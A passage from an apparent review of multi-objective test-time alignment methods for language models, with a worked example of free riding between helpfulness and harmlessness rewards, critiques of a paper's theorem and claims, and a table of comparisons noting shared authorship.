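With τ = 1, the best candidate exceeds the average by only 0.50, so neither objective pays and the model doesn't change. With τ = 0.25, helpfulness pays 0.52 for A and 0.12 for C, while harmlessness pays 0.52 for B and 0.12 for C. C benefits both objectives, but each gains when the other pays for it. C, the compromise, therefore receives the smallest total payment and becomes the least likely reply. Economists call this free riding, and it works against the users multi-objective methods are meant to serve.

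The paper's Theorem 3 describes the equilibrium as the policy with the highest weighted reward after penalties for departing from the frozen model. That policy would never rank C last here, so the theorem does not seem to cover cases where an objective rewards only some of the candidates.

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* reports that its method consistently outperformed existing test-time methods. It calls the method training-free, but the method requires an ARM that has already been trained for each objective.

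The robust decoding of Son and colleagues also departs from fixed weights, since it prioritizes whichever objective has the lowest predicted value. Neither HV nor MIP measures how well a system protects its lowest-scoring objective. In the first table of this section, the system that ignores requests keeps every objective at 3 or above, while the system that follows them has one objective at 1 at each extreme. A provider that needs a guaranteed minimum should compare the lowest objective scores directly.

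### Who beat whom

Researchers have more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune its competitors. A comparison is therefore more trustworthy when the group running it invented neither method. There are fewer such comparisons than there seem to be, because Yuancheng Xu, the first author of the GenARM paper, also co-wrote the PARM paper.

| Study | Winner | Beaten | Measure | Who proposed the winner |
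|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Separate ARMs | Merging | Front of GPT-4 win rates | The same group |
| Lin and colleagues | PARM | Merging, mixing, separate ARMs | HV and MIP | The same group |
| Lin and colleagues | Separate ARMs | Mixing | HV | A group with a shared author |
| Lin and colleagues | Mixing | Separate ARMs | MIP | Another group |
| *UniARM* | UniARM | Merging, mixing, separate ARMs, PARM | HV and MIP | The same group |
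| *UniARM* | PARM | Merging, mixing, separate ARMs | HV and MIP | Another group |
| *UniARM* | Separate ARMs | Mixing | HV | Another group |
| *UniARM* | Mixing | Separate ARMs | MIP | Another group |
| Carleton and colleagues | MAVIS | Merging, mixing | Fronts of average rewards | The same group |
| Carleton and colleagues | MAVIS | Merging | Judge's verdicts, 7B and 13B | The same group |
| Carleton and colleagues | Prompt-conditioned model | MAVIS | Judge's verdicts, 7B | Another group |
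| Carleton and colleagues | MAVIS | PARM | Most of the front; near tie with the judge | The same group |
| *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* | Common-agency game | Existing test-time methods | Overall claim | The same group |
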